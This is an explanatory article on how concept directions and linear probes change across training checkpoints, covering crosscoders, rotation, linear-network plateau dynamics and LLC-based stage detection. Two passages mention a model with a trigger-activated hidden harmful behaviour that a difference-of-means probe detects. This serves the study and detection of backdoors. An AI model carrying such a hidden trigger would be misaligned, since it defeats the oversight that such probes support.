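# Sudden changes of concept directions at phase transitions in training

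## Concept directions, checkpoints and what counts as a jump

A language model represents many concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations. For example, its activations for true and false statements, or for sentences with singular and plural subjects, tend to separate along some direction in that space. A linear probe is a small classifier that measures how far an activation lies along that direction and uses the result to predict which kind of input the model received. Probes take little compute to fit and run, which has made them a standard tool for studying and monitoring models.

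Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, which also moves its concept directions. Developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A probe fitted at one checkpoint degrades slowly at later ones if the direction drifts slowly, so refitting it occasionally is enough. But if the direction turns sharply at certain points in training, the probe may work at one checkpoint and be useless at the next.

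*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which is about transferring beliefs between checkpoints, reuses a probe in this way. Its truth probe is fitted to 1,600 short statements, half of them true, about translations, numerical inequalities, cities and general facts. The paper uses the probe only at layers where its AUROC on those statements is at least 0.95. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one; guessing gives 0.5.) It then applies the same frozen probe to the activations of every modified model and reports the resulting "probe drift".

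*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) aims to reuse probes across checkpoints, training them on early pretraining checkpoints to forecast how later ones will perform on benchmarks. On the model Apertus-8B, a probe from step 400,000 still reached an AUROC of 0.74 at the final checkpoint, step 2,627,000. These probes are more complex than linear probes. An alternative design in the same paper, which learns small adjustments to the model's own weight matrices, worked less well over time as those matrices changed. Explaining why reuse works in some cases and not others requires knowing what changed in the model.

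### How researchers find a direction

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens and keeps one vector for each token position. Every layer reads that vector and adds something to it, so that after layer ℓ

h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added),

where h_0 is the token's initial embedding. This running sum is the residual stream. Its width d is the number of entries in the vector: 768 in Pythia-160M and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B, two members of a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI released together with their intermediate checkpoints.

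The simplest probe computes a score w·h + b from the model's activation vector h and predicts that the concept is present when the score is positive. The vector w is the concept direction, and b sets the threshold. Both are fitted by logistic regression on labelled examples. A refitted probe learns new values of w and b at the checkpoint being tested, while a frozen probe keeps the values from an earlier checkpoint.

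One can also find a concept direction without a classifier, by averaging the activations over examples with the concept and subtracting the average over examples without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt would set off. Researchers computed the difference of means from a small set of prompts that asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, some with the answer "yes" and some with "no". Projection onto that direction picked out the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the prompts used to compute it contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

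A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation x as

x̂ = b + f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + …,

where v_i is the direction of feature i and f_i(x) is a non-negative number for how active the feature is. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the f_i, so that only a few features are active on any one token. A person then looks at the texts that activate a feature most and gives it a name.

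Following a feature through training is harder. If one fits a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint, feature 12 in one dictionary has no connection to feature 12 in the next. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that matching features afterwards is error-prone, because dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn partly different features. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) use a method called SAE-Track, which starts each checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous one so that the numbering carries over. They found that directions were still drifting after the meanings of their features had settled.

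The other solution is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder fitted to several checkpoints at once. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applied crosscoders, which were originally used across the layers of one model, to training checkpoints. For each input, all checkpoints share one set of feature activations, but each feature has a separate direction v_i at each checkpoint. The angle between a feature's directions at two checkpoints shows how far it has turned. The length of v_i, called the decoder norm, shows how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. A feature's norm can grow a great deal without its direction turning, and a plot of decoder norms does not show whether the direction has turned.

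### Decodable, aligned, reusable

A concept's direction can "change" between checkpoints in several senses. A linear probe may become able or unable to decode the concept, the direction may point a different way, or a probe trained at an earlier checkpoint may stop working when applied without retraining. These changes don't always occur together.

Decodability is the weakest of these. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated two hidden variables, passed them through a fixed random map, and fed the result into a neural network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear readout recovered the variables almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network. Their experiments concern simulated data and vision models, but the argument is general because, with enough random features,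 some linear combination of them will fit almost any smooth target. High accuracy at an early checkpoint therefore does not show that training has produced a direction for the concept. The obvious remedy is to fit the same probe before training begins, as He and colleagues do at step 0. They also fit one probe to the prompt's tokens alone and another to random numbers.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) defines *direction stability* by comparing the angles of the directions that separate the classes before and after training. It is near 1 when the same direction still separates the classes and near 0 when the new direction is almost perpendicular to the old one. The paper distinguishes this from *representation drift*, the average cosine distance between a model's hidden states for the same examples at two checkpoints. The two measures can disagree widely. For example, if training adds the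 same large vector to every activation, representation drift is high, but the difference between the class means does not change.

That example also breaks a frozen probe. Adding a constant vector c to every activation adds w·c to every score. If w·c is large enough, all the scores land on the same side of the threshold and accuracy on balanced data falls to 50%, even though the direction hasn't changed. A frozen probe can also keep working after the direction turns. In the hidden-behaviour case, the original researchers attributed their success to the two clusters of activations being so far apart that they stay separate when projected onto many different directions. A frozen probe whose w lies at 60° to the new direction still keeps half the distance between the class means, since cos 60° = 0.5. That may be enough for well-separated classes, depending on the spread within each class. A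 frozen probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence of whether the direction turned, and the angle remains unknown if a study reports only probe accuracies.

### What "sudden" can mean

Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" for a qualitative shift in a model's behaviour or representations, without assuming that the shift is discontinuous or that behaviour and representations shift together. For directions one can be more exact. Let d_s and d_t be a concept's directions at training steps s and t. The angle between them is

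θ(s, t) = arccos( d_s·d_t / (‖d_s‖ ‖d_t‖) ),

and θ(s, t) / (t − s) is the average rate of change in degrees per step. A turn is a stretch of training in which this rate is much higher than it is before and after.

Why define it relative to the surrounding training? Because a literal jump is impossible, at least under idealized conditions. Xu and colleagues give the argument as a theorem. Suppose that training uses plain gradient descent, so that each step moves the weights by the learning rate η times the gradient. If the gradient's norm never exceeds G, the weights move by at most ηG. Suppose also that the activations are Lipschitz in the weights with constant L, meaning that moving the weights by some distance moves an activation by at most L times that distance. Then

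‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖ ≤ η · L · G.

A class-mean direction is the difference between two class means. Each mean moves by at most ηLG in a step, so the difference moves by at most 2ηLG.

This result is weaker than it looks. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real training may deviate from their assumptions, and in one respect it nearly always does. Language models are usually trained with Adam or a related optimizer, which rescales the update to each weight, so a bound on the gradient no longer bounds the update. Bounding the update directly would repair the argument. But L and G are worst-case constants, and the theorem gives no values for them, so it does not determine how many degrees a direction may turn in a hundred steps. Change can still be fast wherever updates are large or activations are sensitive to them. The theorem rules out only instantaneous change. At a fine enough scale, every turn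 is spread over some number of steps, and "abrupt" can only mean fast compared with the training before and after it.

When there are fewer labelled examples than dimensions in the residual stream, many different vectors w separate the examples perfectly, and which one logistic regression returns depends on the sample and the regularization. Two probes fitted to different halves of the data at the same checkpoint can therefore differ by a sizeable angle. A change in direction between checkpoints has to exceed that angle to be distinguished from noise.

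Steps are only one way to measure training time, and their size changes with the learning rate. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) accounts for this by plotting a language model's abrupt acquisition of syntax against the number of steps, the weights' distance from their starting point, their overall magnitude, and the length of the path they have travelled. The transition was abrupt on all four scales. It also came well after the warmup (the initial rise of the learning rate) ended at step 10,000, while the step size was falling steadily, so a sudden change in step size is an unlikely cause. These measurements don't track a concept direction, but the same check would work for one. If a direction's sudden turn no longer looked sudden when plotted against path length, it would only show that the model was taking bigger steps.

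### How large an angle is large

Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives this for two independent random unit vectors in d dimensions. If we rotate the coordinate system so that one vector lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d entries sum to 1, so by symmetry each entry averages zero and its square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d.

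At width 768, the typical cosine between two random directions is 0.036 in size, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that over 99.7% of random pairs fall within three times that value, or about ±0.108. At width 4,096, the width of Pythia-6.9B, the typical size is 1/64, or 0.016, which corresponds to an angle within about a degree of 90°. These values are the baseline for unrelated directions, so if a concept's directions at two checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B have a cosine of 0.02, nothing measurable is left of the old direction.

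The floor of 0.016 is too low for real models. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) examined the input embeddings of a range of transformers and found that in almost all of them, any two tokens are considerably similar and strongly negative cosines are rare. If the directions of unrelated concepts also share a common component, their cosines may be well above 0.016, and a cosine of 0.2 between two checkpoints could come from that component alone. A better baseline is the cosine between different concepts in the same model.

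How far a direction turns over many steps depends on whether the steps point the same way. Suppose a direction moves by 0.05° at every step. If every step turns it the same way, the changes add up to 50° after 1,000 steps, and the cosine with the starting direction falls to 0.64. If the steps are independent, they are nearly perpendicular to one another for the reason just given, so their squares add. The total is then 0.05° × √1,000, or about 1.6°, and the cosine stays above 0.999. A direction can therefore begin to turn about thirty times faster over 1,000 steps without taking larger steps, because its steps start to point the same way.

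### The spacing of checkpoints

Nobody observes every step. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints at step 0, at the powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000, for a total of 154. This schedule has the advantage of covering early training closely. It also makes a steady drift look like a jump. Here is what a plot would show for a direction that turns at a constant 0.05° per step, always the same way:

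| Checkpoint (step) | Angle from start | Change since previous checkpoint | Cosine with start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.2° | 1.6° | 0.998 |
| 128 | 6.4° | 3.2° | 0.994 |
| 256 | 12.8° | 6.4° | 0.975 |
| 512 | 25.6° | 12.8° | 0.902 |
| 1,000 | 50.0° | 24.4° | 0.643 |
| 2,000 | 100.0° | 50.0° | −0.174 |

Plotting the checkpoints at equal intervals or on a logarithmic axis makes the direction falsely appear to stay still for the first hundred steps and then turn suddenly between steps 512 and 2,000. Part of this false impression comes from the cosine, which changes little at small angles. The first 10° of a turn lower it by 0.015, while the 10° between 40° and 50° lower it by 0.123.

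Dividing each change by the number of steps removes this artefact but introduces another. Suppose the direction does not move at all, but random fitting error makes each fit differ from the previous one by 5°. The measured rate is then 5° per step between steps 1 and 2, and 0.005° per step between steps 10,000 and 11,000. The direction would appear to move quickly at first and then slow down a thousandfold, entirely because of fitting error. Anyone who claims an early turn based on closely spaced checkpoints needs to report how much repeated fits at a single checkpoint differ.

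Wide gaps between checkpoints can also hide a real turn. A direction that turns by 40° within 100 steps and then stops has a peak rate of 0.4° per step, but measured across a gap of 1,000 steps, the rate is 0.04° per step, a little below the steady drift in the table. The measured angle also saturates at about 90° once the old and new directions are unrelated, however much further the direction moves. Path lengths can miss movement between checkpoints too. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* could only approximate the path of the weights by straight lines between saved checkpoints, which leave out any detour.

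Some studies use very few checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) fits crosscoders to three checkpoints of Pythia-1B, taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. This design is reasonable for finding which features appear, persist or vanish. But the interval from 4 to 286 billion tokens is 94 times as long as the one from 1 to 4 billion, and a feature whose direction differs between the start and end of that longer interval may have changed suddenly or gradually.

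The choice of models is also narrow. Xu and colleagues count about 1,450 available intermediate checkpoints for the OLMo family, only 21 for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and none for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3. This is one reason so much of the evidence on moving directions comes from Pythia.

### When everything turns together

A concept direction can also change because the whole space has rotated. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out particular axes, so one can rotate the space and preserve the relevant computation. If every activation h becomes Rh for some rotation R, and the weights of every component that reads from the stream are rotated to match, the model computes what it did before. A frozen probe w, however, now computes w·(Rh) and may fail completely, although nothing about the concept has changed. Applying R to the probe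 as well restores its output, since (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h, and the same R works for every other concept's probe.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a measurement of this kind on the small model Pythia-70m, between steps 3,000 and 143,000. A reconstruction fitted to the layer 3 activations at one checkpoint explained 0.907 of their variance. When applied unchanged to the other checkpoint, it scored −0.86, far worse than always guessing the average activation. After a single rotation, it scored 0.73. The size of the rotation given in the paper implies that an arbitrary direction in this 512-dimensional space turned by roughly 44° (the average cosine is 0.72).

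A shared rotation therefore accounted for most of the failure, and the remaining gap between 0.73 and 0.907 is change that no single rotation can undo. A small transformer trained on nested brackets changed much less between steps 30,000 and 58,000, and reuse without any correction explained 0.90 to 0.95 of the variance. Each comparison uses only two checkpoints, so they show that the space rotated but not whether it rotated gradually.

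The angles between concept directions at each checkpoint help distinguish a common rotation from the movement of a single concept. A common rotation preserves all of these angles. If one concept moves by itself, its angles to the others will generally change, while the angles among the others stay the same. Comparing how far each direction has moved is not enough. *Capsule Lens* (2026) tracked many concepts while a model was fine-tuned with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. After 200 steps, every concept plotted for layer 27 had drifted from its original axis by a cosine distance between 0.018 and 0.033, or about 11° to 15°. Such a narrow range suggests a shared cause but does not prove a common rotation, because each direction could have turned by 12° in a different way. A common rotation also doesn't have to turn every direction equally. For example, a rotation within one plane leaves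 all directions perpendicular to that plane unchanged.

Researchers usually estimate the shared part by Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation or reflection R that minimizes the sum of ‖Ra_i − b_i‖², where a₁, a₂, … are one set of vectors and b₁, b₂, … are their counterparts. In high dimensions, this can produce an excellent fit between unrelated sets. Suppose we align ten concept directions from one checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B with ten unrelated directions from another. If the directions within each set are close to mutually perpendicular, as random directions at width 4,096 are, some rotation will carry one set almost exactly onto the other, even if every concept direction has changed relative to everything else in the model. The alignment therefore has to be fitted to many more activations than the space has dimensions, and tested on concept directions that were not used to fit it.

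## How gradual updates can turn a direction suddenly

A direction can stay nearly still for much of training and then turn quickly, even when the learning rate is constant. The best-understood explanation comes from networks simple enough to solve on paper.

### Plateaus in linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinearity between them, so it can represent only what a single matrix can. But *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes that adding even one hidden layer dramatically changes how such a network learns. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solved these dynamics exactly and found long plateaus followed by rapid drops in error, similar to those seen in nonlinear networks.

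The smallest possible case shows where a plateau comes from. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and outputs uvx for an input x, when the right answer is sx. Its loss is ½(s − uv)², if the inputs have unit variance. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, u changes at the rate v(s − uv) and v at the rate u(s − uv). Each weight's rate of change contains the other weight as a factor, so when both are tiny, both barely move. If u and v start out equal, their product a = uv follows

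da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The solution is an S-shaped (logistic) curve. While a is small it grows exponentially, and it levels off as it approaches s. With s = 1, a product that starts at 0.001 takes 3.5 time units to reach half its final size, and one that starts at 0.000001 takes 6.9. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2 units in both cases, so a smaller starting value lengthens the plateau without slowing the rise. Growth at the midpoint is 250 times faster than at a = 0.001, entirely because the gradient is larger. A network with a single weight w has no plateau, because its rate of change, s − w, is largest at the start.

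The point u = v = 0 is a saddle of the loss. The gradient there is zero, but the loss falls if u and v grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. A larger network has many such components, one for each independent pattern of correlation between inputs and outputs, and *Neural networks* (2023) describes deep linear networks as learning them mode by mode. The network learns stronger correlations first. From a start of 0.001, a component with s = 3 reaches half its final size at time 1.3, well before the component with s = 1. If the components grow at sufficiently different times, training moves from near one saddle to near the next and the loss falls in steps. This is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

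### Turning by addition

Growth alone turns nothing. For a direction to turn, it must have at least two components whose proportions change.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the difference between two class means has an old component of fixed strength 1, and that training adds a new component at right angles to it. The new component has strength b, which starts at 0.000001 and grows logistically at rate 1 towards 5:

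db/dt = b(1 − b/5).

The angle between the total direction and the old component is arctan(b).

| Time | Strength of new component | Angle from old direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0° |
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.2° |
| 10 | 0.022 | 1.3° |
| 12 | 0.16 | 9.0° |
| 13 | 0.41 | 22.1° |
| 14 | 0.97 | 44.1° |
| 15 | 1.98 | 63.2° |
| 16 | 3.20 | 72.6° |
| 20 | 4.95 | 78.6° |

The direction turns by less than 10° in the first 12.1 time units, then goes from 10° to 70° in about 3.5 units. At its fastest it turns by 23.5° per unit, compared with an average of less than 1° per unit during the first 12.1 units. A starting value a thousand times smaller would delay the turn by 6.9 units without changing how long it takes.

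The turn is sudden because b grows in proportion to its size. The new component is too small to affect the direction much for most of its growth, then overtakes the old one within a few units of time. Levelling off at 5 slows the turn. If b grew exponentially without limit, going from 10° to 70° would take only about 2.7 units. If b instead grew by a constant amount per unit of time, the direction would start turning at once, and going from 10° to 70° would take about fifteen times as long as the first 10°.

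The old component stayed the same throughout. The class means are still 1 apart along it at the end, so a frozen probe that reads only this component would work as well as before if the spread within each class along that axis hadn't changed. A probe refitted using the class means would point almost 79° away from the frozen one.

A rotation by 79° would also produce this angle, but the class-mean difference would still have length 1, and its projection onto the old direction would fall to 0.2. After the addition, the projection is still 1 and the length has risen to 5.1. The cosine is 0.2 in both cases, so a study that reports only cosines between checkpoints cannot distinguish them, but one that also reports projections can.

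### Exact dynamics for two concepts

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, apply linear-network theory to concept directions. Their network learns from objects with two binary properties, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Subtracting the mean activation for circles from the mean for squares gives a shape direction, which can be computed separately for red objects and for blue ones. The *abstraction score* is the cosine between these two directions. It is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular, in which case a shape probe fitted on red objects does no better than chance on blue ones.

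Each of the two directions is the sum of a part that both colours share and a part that depends on colour:

- red: 2(shared part + colour-dependent part)
- blue: 2(shared part − colour-dependent part)

Yang and colleagues assume the data are symmetric enough that the two parts are perpendicular. The score is then (1 − q)/(1 + q), where q is the squared length of the colour-dependent part divided by that of the shared part. How the score changes during training depends only on how fast the two parts grow.

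To solve for that growth, they assume that the readout, here the network's last weight matrix, is always at its best value for the current activations, subject to a penalty on large readout weights. Let a be the squared length of either part, in units set by the penalty. It obeys

da/dt = 2ka/(1 + a)²,

where k is larger the more strongly that part is present in both the inputs and the targets. The exact solution is

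½a² + 2a + log a = 2kt + constant.

While a is small, the logarithm dominates, so a grows exponentially. Once a is large, the square dominates, so a grows only as the square root of time.

How sharply the score rises depends on the gap between the two values of k and on the size of the starting weights. As another example, let k be 1 for the shared part and 0.25 for the colour-dependent part, and let the two parts start out equally long, so that the score starts at 0. If both start at a = 0.000001, the score reaches 0.9 by time 2 and peaks just below 1 around time 8. It then falls below 0.9 around time 27 and reaches 0.5 around time 71. If both start at a = 1, the score reaches 0.33 at time 5.5, rises slowly to 0.39 by time 24, and then falls back. The final value is 0.33 in both cases, because it depends on the data and not on the starting weights. Yang and colleagues prove that, in general,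 smaller starting weights bring the score closer to 1 before it settles, and keep it near 1 for longer.

In the first case, the directions line up while the loss is still on its plateau. When the score reaches 0.9, the squared length of the shared part is only about 0.00005, far too small to affect the loss noticeably. The squared length doesn't reach 1 until about time 8. Dating the change by the drop in loss would therefore put it too late.

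But this early alignment relies on the theory's weakest assumption, since a real readout usually starts untrained and has to learn along with everything else. Yang and colleagues compared their simplified training with ordinary training over 12 random seeds and found that the two differed early and came together later. They conclude that the assumption is useful for the later dynamics but does not faithfully describe the earliest period, which is when the sharp rise happens.

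The score compares two contexts at one moment in training, but the same equations also imply a change over time that the paper doesn't spell out. The shape direction among red objects has two parts. Each part keeps its own direction and changes only in length, so the shape direction turns as their proportions change. With the small starting weights above, it turns by about 32° in the first 2 time units. If researchers instead measure shape over equal numbers of red and blue objects, the colour-dependent parts cancel and the direction doesn't turn. Whether they observe a turn can therefore depend on which examples they use to compute the class means.

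Small components grow more abruptly in deeper networks. With one hidden layer, each doubling of a small component takes the same time. With two hidden layers, in the balanced case that Yang and colleagues solve, a small component of size a grows at a rate proportional to a^1.5, so each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before.

Yang and colleagues trained small image-recognition networks with 20 random seeds. As the theory implies, larger starting weights lowered the highest score reached, and deeper networks ended with higher scores. Their language-model experiment used only a finished model, Gemma 4 E2B. Replacing a nonlinearity with the identity function raised the abstraction score for all 18 bilingual concepts tested, which supports a different part of the theory. Nobody has yet checked the predicted trajectory against a language model's checkpoints.

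### Splitting at a critical value

*Feature Lottery?* (Fuming Yang, 2026) studies when a network's activations first become separable into clusters. It uses a passive probe, which learns from the activations without influencing them. The probe models the activations with K Gaussian bell curves of equal width, whose centres all start at the average activation. It also learns a precision β, which is 1 divided by the variance of each bell curve.

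Whether the pile is stable depends on how wide the bell curves are compared with the data. Suppose the activations have variance σ² along some axis. When the centres begin to separate along that axis, the curvature of the probe's loss is

(β/K)(1 − βσ²).

Positive curvature pushes the centres back together. The curvature first becomes negative along the axis where the activations vary most, when β exceeds the critical value β_c = 1/σ²_max. The control ratio β/β_c is therefore the largest variance in the activations divided by the variance of a bell curve. When the ratio is below 1, keeping the centres together fits the data as well as any nearby arrangement. Above 1, the centres fit better if they move apart, but the symmetric starting point doesn't determine which way each one moves. This is a *pitchfork bifurcation*, named after the shape of its diagram, in which one stable state is replaced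 by two.

If ε is the distance the centres have moved apart, then near the critical value

dε/dt = (β − β_c)ε − cε³ + noise,

with c a positive constant. Apart from the noise, this has the same structure as the growth of a component in a linear network: exponential at first, then saturating. Just past the critical value, the growth rate β − β_c is close to zero, so the split can remain invisible long after the pile has become unstable. In Yang's modular-addition runs the ratio passed 1 within about 60 steps, even in the runs that never generalized. Crossing the critical value is thus not enough to produce a visible change.

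The equation also implies that noise turns a short vector more easily than a long one. Noise spreads a vector's angle at a rate proportional to 1 divided by its squared length, so when a vector grows tenfold, its angle spreads a hundred times more slowly. A new component's direction is therefore mostly settled while the component is small, and growth then makes it hard to change.

Yang tested this on sparse autoencoders trained for 20,000 steps on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. The language model was frozen, so the results concern how an autoencoder's features form, not how a language model's directions move in pretraining. Yang scored each feature by its purity, the share of its 100 most strongly activating tokens that have the same part of speech. At step 46, a feature's purity had almost no correlation with its final purity (0.03). The correlation rose to 0.16 at step 261, when Yang says the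 transition begins, and 0.41 at step 1,000. The purest tenth of features at step 1,000 had an average final purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the least pure tenth and 0.22 expected for randomly chosen tokens. These figures come from three seeds.

Early purity partly predicts final purity, but this doesn't show that directions become fixed at the onset, because Yang could not measure the angle between a feature's early and late directions and used purity as a stand-in. The correlation also kept rising, to 0.88 at step 10,000, so much about final purity was still undetermined at step 1,000.

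Other experiments provide weaker evidence. Yang disrupted the training of an image model in several ways to see whether the ratio would give early warning. In one case, the ratio departed from its normal course at epoch 2 and accuracy did so at epoch 10, but Yang used only one seed per condition and chose the thresholds after seeing the data. The ratio is also difficult to use directly on language models. Activations in layer 6 of Pythia-160M vary about 380 times as much along their main axis as along an average one, so a probe attached to them starts out above the critical value and never visibly crosses it.

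### When a new feature displaces old ones

When a direction turns by addition, its old component stays where it is. If the network is short of dimensions, however, the old component may have to move too. This shortage occurs in toy models of superposition, which are small networks that have to store more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular.

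Suppose a network stores five features in a plane, where feature i has the direction vector w_i. When only feature i is active, with value 1, the network's output for feature j is w_i·w_j if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The correct output is 1 for feature i and 0 for the others, and the loss is the sum of squared errors over the five cases.

Four unit vectors arranged in a square represent four features perfectly, since no two of them have a positive dot product. If the fifth vector is zero, the loss is 1. If it has a small length r and the other four stay in place, the loss rises to 1 + r⁴, because the interference with its neighbours cancels the gain from representing the fifth feature. The loss falls only if the neighbours swing apart and shrink slightly, and then only to about 1 − r⁴, which is an improvement of 0.0001 at r = 0.1.

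The square is therefore a saddle point, and the loss is exceptionally flat along the direction leading away from it. Under gradient flow, r grows at a rate proportional to r³, so each doubling takes a quarter of the time of the one before. A regular pentagon has a loss of about 0.80. If the new feature appears midway between two old ones, moving from the square to the pentagon turns those two by 27° and the other two by 9°. The rearrangement is discrete in that the network doesn't settle with the fifth feature only slightly represented. This calculation covers the simplest case, and using only two dimensions exaggerates the effect. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, one new feature can fit without pushing any old one far, so a large displacement would need many new features at once.

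### What these models leave out

These calculations assume that a small gradient produces a small update. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients, so even a tiny gradient can produce a step of ordinary size. In the extreme case where u and v grow at constant speed, their product grows as the square of time. If the new component in the earlier illustration grew this way, the first 10° would take about a third as long as the turn from 10° to 70°, instead of 3.5 times as long, and there would hardly be a plateau. In a real language model, however, each weight receives gradients from many concepts at once. Adam rescales their total, so one weak concept may still grow slowly. The linear theory does not determine which effect is stronger.

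Transformers also contain normalization layers, which rescale each activation to a standard size before passing it to the next layer. If a new component grows large enough to lengthen the whole activation, normalization shrinks the other components. An old component can therefore be weaker when it reaches the next layer, even if it hasn't changed in the residual stream.

Finally, the solvable models have few concepts, and the concepts barely interact. Yang and colleagues study two concepts, with symmetries that let each part grow independently, and they list deep nonlinear networks as a case that their theory does not easily cover. A language model learns many correlated concepts. If a direction gains a hundred small components at different times, each growing along its own S-shaped curve, the direction appears to drift steadily. It turns sharply only if it gains one large component, or many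 components that grow at the same time.

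## How training stages are detected

The networks in the previous section are simple enough that researchers can calculate when a component will grow. For a real transformer, they have to track some quantity across checkpoints and look for when it changes. The loss can hide sudden changes because it averages over everything the model is learning. Developmental interpretability, a research programme on how structure forms inside models during training, mainly uses the local learning coefficient (LLC) instead.

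### The local learning coefficient

Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is w², which is lowest at w = 0. The loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the interval 100-fold for w² but only 10-fold for w⁴. The exponents 1/2 and 1/4 are the local learning coefficients (LLCs) of these losses. A lower LLC means a more degenerate loss, in which more of the nearby weights do almost as well as the best ones. If the loss doesn't depend on w at all, the LLC is 0.

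With many weights, length becomes volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near a minimum w* whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number, equal to 1 in the examples here. When a loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, the exponents add up, so w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. The LLC therefore works like a count of the weights in use, with each ordinary quadratic one counting for 1/2. Steepness doesn't matter, since 100w² has the same LLC as w². The two-weight network with output uvx has an LLC of only 1/2 at its solution uv = s, because one can double u and halve v without changing the output.

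Nobody can compute this volume for a transformer. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimate the LLC by sampling instead. Starting from a checkpoint's weights w*, the sampler repeatedly takes a small gradient step on a random batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards w*. It visits weights w with a probability proportional to

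exp( −nβ·ℓ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² ),

where ℓ is the loss, nβ sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss, and γ sets how strongly it stays near w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at w*).

The factor nβ gives the correct values in simple cases. Without the pull towards w*, if the loss is w², its average over the samples is 1/(2nβ), so λ̂ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), so λ̂ = 1/4.

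The pull makes the estimate depend on steepness after all. For a loss of aw², a short calculation gives

λ̂ = ½ · 2nβa / (2nβa + γ).

This is close to 1/2 when a is large, but only 1/4 when 2nβa = γ, so a shallow quadratic valley can look the same as a quartic one. The theory also defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and a model that is still training isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training when the pull was strong enough, but they regard the reason as an open problem. The method also takes a lot of compute. Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint of a language model with about 3 million parameters took around 200 GPU hours.

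### From a curve to stage boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues divide training into stages by smoothing the LLC estimates and computing the slope of the curve against the logarithm of the training step. They place a boundary wherever the slope is zero, at a peak, a trough or a plateau. The slope of a plateau is rarely exactly zero, so they accept its flattest point if the slope there is within a chosen tolerance of zero. The boundaries therefore depend on the tolerance, the amount of smoothing and the spacing of the checkpoints.

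This rule places stage boundaries at the pauses between changes. If the LLC is level until step 1,000, climbs steeply, and is level again from step 2,000, the boundaries fall near those two steps, with the fastest change between them. So if a concept direction turns when the LLC changes fastest, it should turn in the middle of a stage and change unusually little at the boundaries. The rule works only in hindsight, because a pause looks like the end of development until the LLC starts changing again.

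### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues studied a language model with only two layers, both made of attention heads, which move information between token positions. They trained it to predict the next token on part of the Pile, a large text dataset. They used the LLC curve to divide training into five stages, then looked for changes in the model that coincided with each stage.

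| Stage | Steps | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It starts using token positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads become induction heads, and earlier text becomes more useful for prediction |
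| LM5 | 17,000 onwards | None |

The evidence is strongest for the boundary at step 900. Around that step, the model's predictions came closest to the frequencies of token pairs in the training data, with a cross-entropy only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. Setting the positional embedding (the learned vectors that encode each token's position in the text) to zero had a negligible effect on the loss before this step but clearly increased it afterwards. The loss curve alone doesn't clearly show the language model's boundaries.

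The language-model measurement that comes closest to tracking a concept direction is also from LM2. During this stage, the first-layer and second-layer heads that would later form the induction circuit began to write to and read from a shared subspace of the residual stream, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. However, this measures the overlap between weight matrices, not how the direction of any particular concept moved.

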